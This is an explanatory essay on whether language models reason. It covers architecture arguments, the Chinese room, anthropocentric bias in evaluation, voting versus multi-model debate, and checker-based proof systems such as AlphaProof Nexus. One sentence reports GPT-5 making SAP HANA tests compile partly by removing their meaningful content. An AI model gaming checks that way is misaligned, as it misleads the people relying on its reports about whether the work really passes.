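A better test would change something that affects the human mistake and see whether the model responds in the same way. In a 2005 study, Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found that people showed more belief bias when they had only ten seconds to answer. If a model also showed more belief bias when it had fewer tokens to reason with, that would be stronger evidence of a common cause than similar error rates, though still not proof. Different mistakes are just as hard to interpret as similar ones. People and models struggled with opposite versions of Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, but that does not show that either was incapable of reasoning.

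## Should architecture or teamwork between models change the verdict?

Some critics think the way language models work already shows that they cannot reason, so there is no need to test them or compare them with people. Others accept the test results but doubt that they should be credited to the model, since many of the best results come from systems that combine several models, or a model and a proof checker.

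### Can a next-token predictor reason?

The most common argument from architecture has three premises.

1. A language model writes by predicting the next token.
2. A system that does this uses only its knowledge of which words tend to follow which.
3. Reasoning takes something more, which is working out what follows from the information given.

If all three premises are true, a language model does not reason. A model does produce one token at a time, but that describes only how its answer comes out, and the task does not limit it to word patterns. Training favours accurate predictions, however the network makes them. Suppose a document contains a sum of two ten-digit numbers that nobody has added in print before. No pattern of words gives the digits of the answer, so the only reliable way to predict them is to add. Reinforcement learning weakens the second premise further, because it rewards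 correct answers rather than likely ones. Anthropic's researchers also found intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as identifying Texas before answering that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin.

Someone who accepts all this may still object that a model only manipulates symbols without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known version of this objection in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer also follows formal rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

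According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his own ignorance proves little, because a mind that understood Chinese might run on his brain without sharing its knowledge with him. The quality of the answers can't settle the dispute, because Searle assumed they were perfect.

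The Chinese room argument is little help in judging transformers because it applies to every computer program. It cannot count against one design in particular, and adding loops or more models would not affect it. It also does not predict any mistakes. Block's lookup machine raises a narrower question, since he objected to how that machine found its replies, not to programs in general.

### Does a machine have to reason as people do?

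*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers guard against seeing human qualities in models but overlook the opposite error. It defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions and describes two ways researchers can miss it.

The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of ability. Sometimes a model fails because the test makes an irrelevant demand. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Models often do better on the second test, which doesn't require them to judge grammar explicitly. At other times the model has too little computation. The looped model of Geiping and colleagues had to fill the gap in a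 sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few loops and "glow sticks" after more. Memorised answers can also interfere. A small transformer had formed a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised kept spoiling its results until further training removed them.

Unequal conditions distort comparisons with people in the same way. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

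The other error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a method lacks generality because people don't use it. They argue that a model that had learned an unfamiliar algorithm for adding any two numbers would be competent at addition, while one that relied on a giant table of sums would not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", the refusal to see humanlike abilities in animals.

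Millière and Rathkopf argue that human thought is a good place to start looking for reasoning, but not a condition that every reasoner has to meet. They are answering the objection that people are the right standard because human thought is the only undisputed example of reasoning in language, and models learned from human text. Including human biology in the definition of reasoning settles an empirical question by definition.

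Their idea of competence under ideal conditions can be used to excuse almost any failure. For example, language models do well on analogies between strings of letters but worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Another blamed the counting that a shuffled alphabet requires, which models do badly without running code. To decide between such explanations, Millière and Rathkopf suggest treating a demand as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that contribute nothing to its usual successes. That is a good criterion, but applying it requires looking inside the model, and until someone does, the counting explanation is only a hypothesis.

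### When the method predicts the failures

The best argument for caring about mechanism is that past success predicts success on new cases only if the method still works on them, and someone who knows the method can often tell where it will fail. For example, someone who knows how many digits a model's addition rule takes into account when working out a carry can write down a sum that the model will get wrong. This argument doesn't rely on human standards.

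Tests that language models wrote for two databases show why it is useful to know what a model has seen in training. Bekmyradov and colleagues print one generated test for LevelDB, whose public code the models had probably seen, beside the original. It is nearly a copy, with a few values changed. When a LevelDB test failed to compile, most models needed only one or two rounds of repair. On the private SAP HANA code, the models improved slowly over all ten rounds, and most levelled off well short of full success. Even allowing for the greater size of the SAP HANA component, a company that had judged the models by their perfect LevelDB scores would have been badly misled about how they would do on its own code.

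Melanie Mitchell accepts that a black box can be useful. She told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work. Still, she wants models to get the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can also trust them in areas where answers are hard to verify. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify each success with an account of how they did it. His position is reasonable for mathematical proofs, because people can find the errors in a proof without knowing how it was produced, but it is much weaker for advice that nobody can check in time.

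Mitchell agrees with Millière and Rathkopf on the main point. All three care whether a model's method is general, and none of them requires it to be human. In another interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell described AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommended adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

### What a design can prove

A theorem about a model's architecture can prove a limit on what the model can do, as Merrill and Sabharwal's does for transformers with a fixed number of layers. But anyone who cites their theorem against a commercial model has to show that its conditions hold. They don't hold for a model that writes a longer chain of thought as the problem grows.

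Architecture can also be evidence about how well a model will generalise. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, handled longer chains of statements than BERT, so a designer might expect looped models to do well on similar tasks. But results can overturn expectations based on architecture. On the ring puzzle, an ordinary transformer that had failed completely mostly succeeded when trained at a lower learning rate.

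Arguments about architecture cannot rule out an ability that people have already observed. If a model has proved a new theorem, any argument that its design makes this impossible has a false premise. A critic may still reasonably suspect that the model found the proof in its training data or got lucky. But the design is the same whether the model recalled the proof or worked it out, so the critic needs evidence about that particular success, such as a leaked solution or failures on close variants.

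### Three votes or fifty tries

Suppose three solvers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If all three fail on the same questions, the vote is always unanimous and accuracy stays at 70%. Voting lowers accuracy when independent solvers are each right less than half the time, so three that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

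Samples from one model tend to share their errors. On AIME questions, o1 was right 74% of the time with one sample and 83% with a vote among 64. If each sample had an independent 74% chance of being right on every question, the vote would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On some questions the model must have given a wrong answer more often than the right one, and taking more samples only makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

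With several possible answers, the right one doesn't need an outright majority. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that if voters answer independently and the right answer is the most likely one, a large enough vote almost always selects it. The guarantee applies when the number of voters exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the difference in probability between the right answer and the next most likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance and three wrong ones have 20% each, K/Δ² is 100. With 1,000 voters, the theorem guarantees 99% accuracy, though in practice far fewer would be enough.

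With a checker, a system can succeed even if its proposer rarely gives the right answer. If the proposer is right 5% of the time and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that 50 independent tries all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so the system succeeds about 92% of the time. But if the proposer is right 5% of the time because it always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest, 50 tries still solve only 5% of problems.

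Later tries can also build on earlier ones. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which a language model writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The first recorded runs proved 83.4% of the entries in its tests, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. The number of olympiad problems solved rose from 5 to 22 out of 24. Since the restarts kept earlier progress, the formula for independent tries doesn't apply to them.

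When most proposals are wrong, even a small flaw in the checker can greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose the system submits the first answer that passes, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The success rate over 50 tries then falls from 92% with a perfect checker to 80%. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the rate falls to 51%. Checking only whether code compiles is even less reliable. GPT-5 eventually got up to 99% of its SAP HANA tests to compile, partly by removing meaningful content from them.

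Lean comes close to the ideal, but *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems for such systems, notes that Lean's guarantee depends on the soundness of its core program, in which people have found and fixed at least one exploitable fault. A more ordinary risk is that someone states the problem incorrectly in Lean. Mathematicians proved the Poincaré conjecture long ago, but one AI system produced a short, correct disproof of the Lean version because that version lacked a condition.

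### Debate against a simple vote

In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then vote. Debates usually beat a single answer, but they also generate more answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among the same number of answers generated separately.

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model debate on seven benchmarks and compared the results with a vote on the copies' first answers, which took less computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models, comparing three rounds of debate among three debaters with a vote over nine separate answers. *MADIAVE* (2025) is one exception to the general pattern. It used GPT-4o to infer unstated attributes of products and allowed each method ten calls to the model.

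| Study | Model | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% (best version) |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% (best version) |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 models, four tasks | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| *MADIAVE* | GPT-4o | 85.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |

Even these budgets favour debate, because debaters have to read one another's answers. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

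Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a simple model of belief. Each debater has a weight for every possible answer and adds one to it whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose a debater has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time, as do its five peers. On average, 3.5 peers give the right answer and 1.5 the wrong one, which raises the debater's weights to 10.5 and 4.5, still 70% on the right answer. Individual debaters may change their minds, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

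In this model, however, debaters only count answers. A peer who points out a mistake has no more influence than a peer who repeats it. The theorem therefore shows that debate doesn't help if arguments have no influence, and real arguments seem to have some. Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed level. But a vote among separate answers from the same mix of models was still about one percentage point more accurate than debate.

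Models in a debate can also adopt the majority's answer too readily. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with letting each copy of a model review its own work. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens for equal or lower accuracy. In the worst case, the debaters adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time, and in some settings the final vote discarded many correct answers that at least one debater had given.

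Some of the poor results may come from faulty tests. Ferreira and colleagues first found debate 1.8 points behind voting, but then noticed that long transcripts had exceeded the models' input limit. Most of these studies also use small models, partly because the strongest models have little room to improve on the same questions. For small models without a checker or different information to share, voting is usually a better use of money than debate. We don't yet know whether frontier models gain more from debating harder problems.

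### From a team of agents to a simple loop

Larger systems give their agents different jobs. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates many strategies for a proof, has reviewers attack each of them, divides the most promising into sections, and sends any faults back to the section where they arose. On 300 theorems from computer science papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% alone and 54.0% inside this system. Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 55.0% inside it.

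The researchers then had Flash write eight critiques of each of Pro's proofs. The system submitted Pro's proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five critiques, and otherwise submitted Flash's own proof. This raised the score to 71.0%. At least one of the two proofs was right for 77.3% of the theorems, close to the 79.3% expected if the models' errors were fully independent. The models therefore had complementary strengths, and using the critiques to choose between proofs captured most of the benefit. But Lin and colleagues did not test Gemini working alone with the same amount of computation. The jump from 30.3% therefore includes the effect of much more computation and doesn't show how much the organisation of the work contributed.

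Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best models succeed partly because ordinary software guides them and verifies their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a clear example. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

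In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof in Lean, the Lean compiler checks it, and any error messages go into the next attempt, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The full version can also use AlphaProof, an earlier system trained on olympiad problems, to fill gaps. Its agents share a pool of proof sketches, which a cheaper Gemini model ranks by how plausible and novel they seem.

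Most of this machinery turned out to be optional. A basic version with only Gemini and the compiler later proved the same nine Erdős results, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers had chosen those nine because the full version had solved them, which should have favoured it in the comparison. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested another simple loop, using the same language model as the full AlphaProof Nexus. On five open Erdős problems, it did at least as well as the full system for no more money. A single attempt in such a loop can still be very long. One successful run of h1 summarised its work and started afresh 1,123 times.

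For these problems, a good model and a reliable checker seem to matter more than an elaborate division of labour. The software connecting them also matters, and can even change which of two models does better. On 100 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple loop but better in h1 at an equal budget.

### The model that worked alone

By contrast, OpenAI (2026) says its unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, without extra software to search through proof strategies. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation with help from OpenAI's Codex.

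Outside mathematicians also checked this proof, but only after the model had finished it, so their approval gives other people reason to believe the result but did not help the model find it. In AlphaProof Nexus, Lean checks the work during the search, so Gemini can make many false steps and rely on Lean to catch them. The OpenAI model had to keep a long argument sound by itself. Its proof is therefore better evidence of what a single model can do, while AlphaProof Nexus better shows what a mathematician can get done for a known price.

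One attempt at one problem does not give a success rate. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

It also doesn't show how hard the step was. Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. An early hint would be to look for a counterexample, which would help because most people believed the conjecture. Another would be to generalise the number system behind Erdős's own construction. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and that the model benefited from its wide knowledge and from pursuing unlikely ideas. He still called the result a milestone and said he would have recommended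 it to a leading journal without hesitation.

Lin and colleagues later gave the same problem to their own system without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a 22-page draft built around the same central idea. If the draft is correct, a team of agents can reach an idea that first came from a different model working alone. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and any trace of that knowledge in the instructions would have been a large hint.

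### Whose proof is it?

People seldom work alone either. When a referee finds a gap in a paper and the author repairs it, the published proof is evidence about the two of them together. The repair doesn't mean that the author cannot reason, or that the author's unrefereed drafts are free of gaps. About 100 mathematicians together proved the classification of finite simple groups, over several hundred papers, and very few people have ever understood the whole proof.

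Assigning credit for AI results requires the same care. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credits AI with solving that problem autonomously. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system that works in Lean, used it to produce a formal proof. The pair solved the problem, but the proof alone doesn't show how much either contributed. In the unit distance case, human mathematicians simplified the model's argument, in one place replacing a set of prime numbers with a single one. The model still deserves credit for the original proof, which was already valid.

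The systems reply is easier to accept for ability than for understanding. AlphaProof Nexus can prove theorems in the sense that it takes in a statement and returns a proof, even if no component could have done so alone. But a list of solved problems doesn't show whether anything in the system understands the theorems.

| What someone wants to know | What they need to do |
|---|---|
| Will this system do the job? | Run the complete system on new tasks with its normal tools and budget, and count the wrong answers it accepts |
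| Does the teamwork help? | Give a single model the same total budget |
| How much does the model contribute? | Swap models within the same system, then run each one without the checker |
| Does the model have a general method? | Test it alone on cases that would defeat a likely shortcut |
| Does it use the steps it appears to use? | Change an internal state or a written step, and see whether the answer changes to match |
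| Does its design impose a limit? | Prove the limit for the number of passes the model actually makes |

None of these tests would satisfy Searle, who thought a program could pass every behavioural test and understand nothing, but they are enough for most practical decisions. A mathematician with a correctly stated problem can use AlphaProof Nexus without knowing how Gemini works, because Lean will reject a bad proof. A hospital that uses the same model to suggest diagnoses has no such checker, and the nine Erdős proofs are of very little use to doctors deciding which suggestions to trust.
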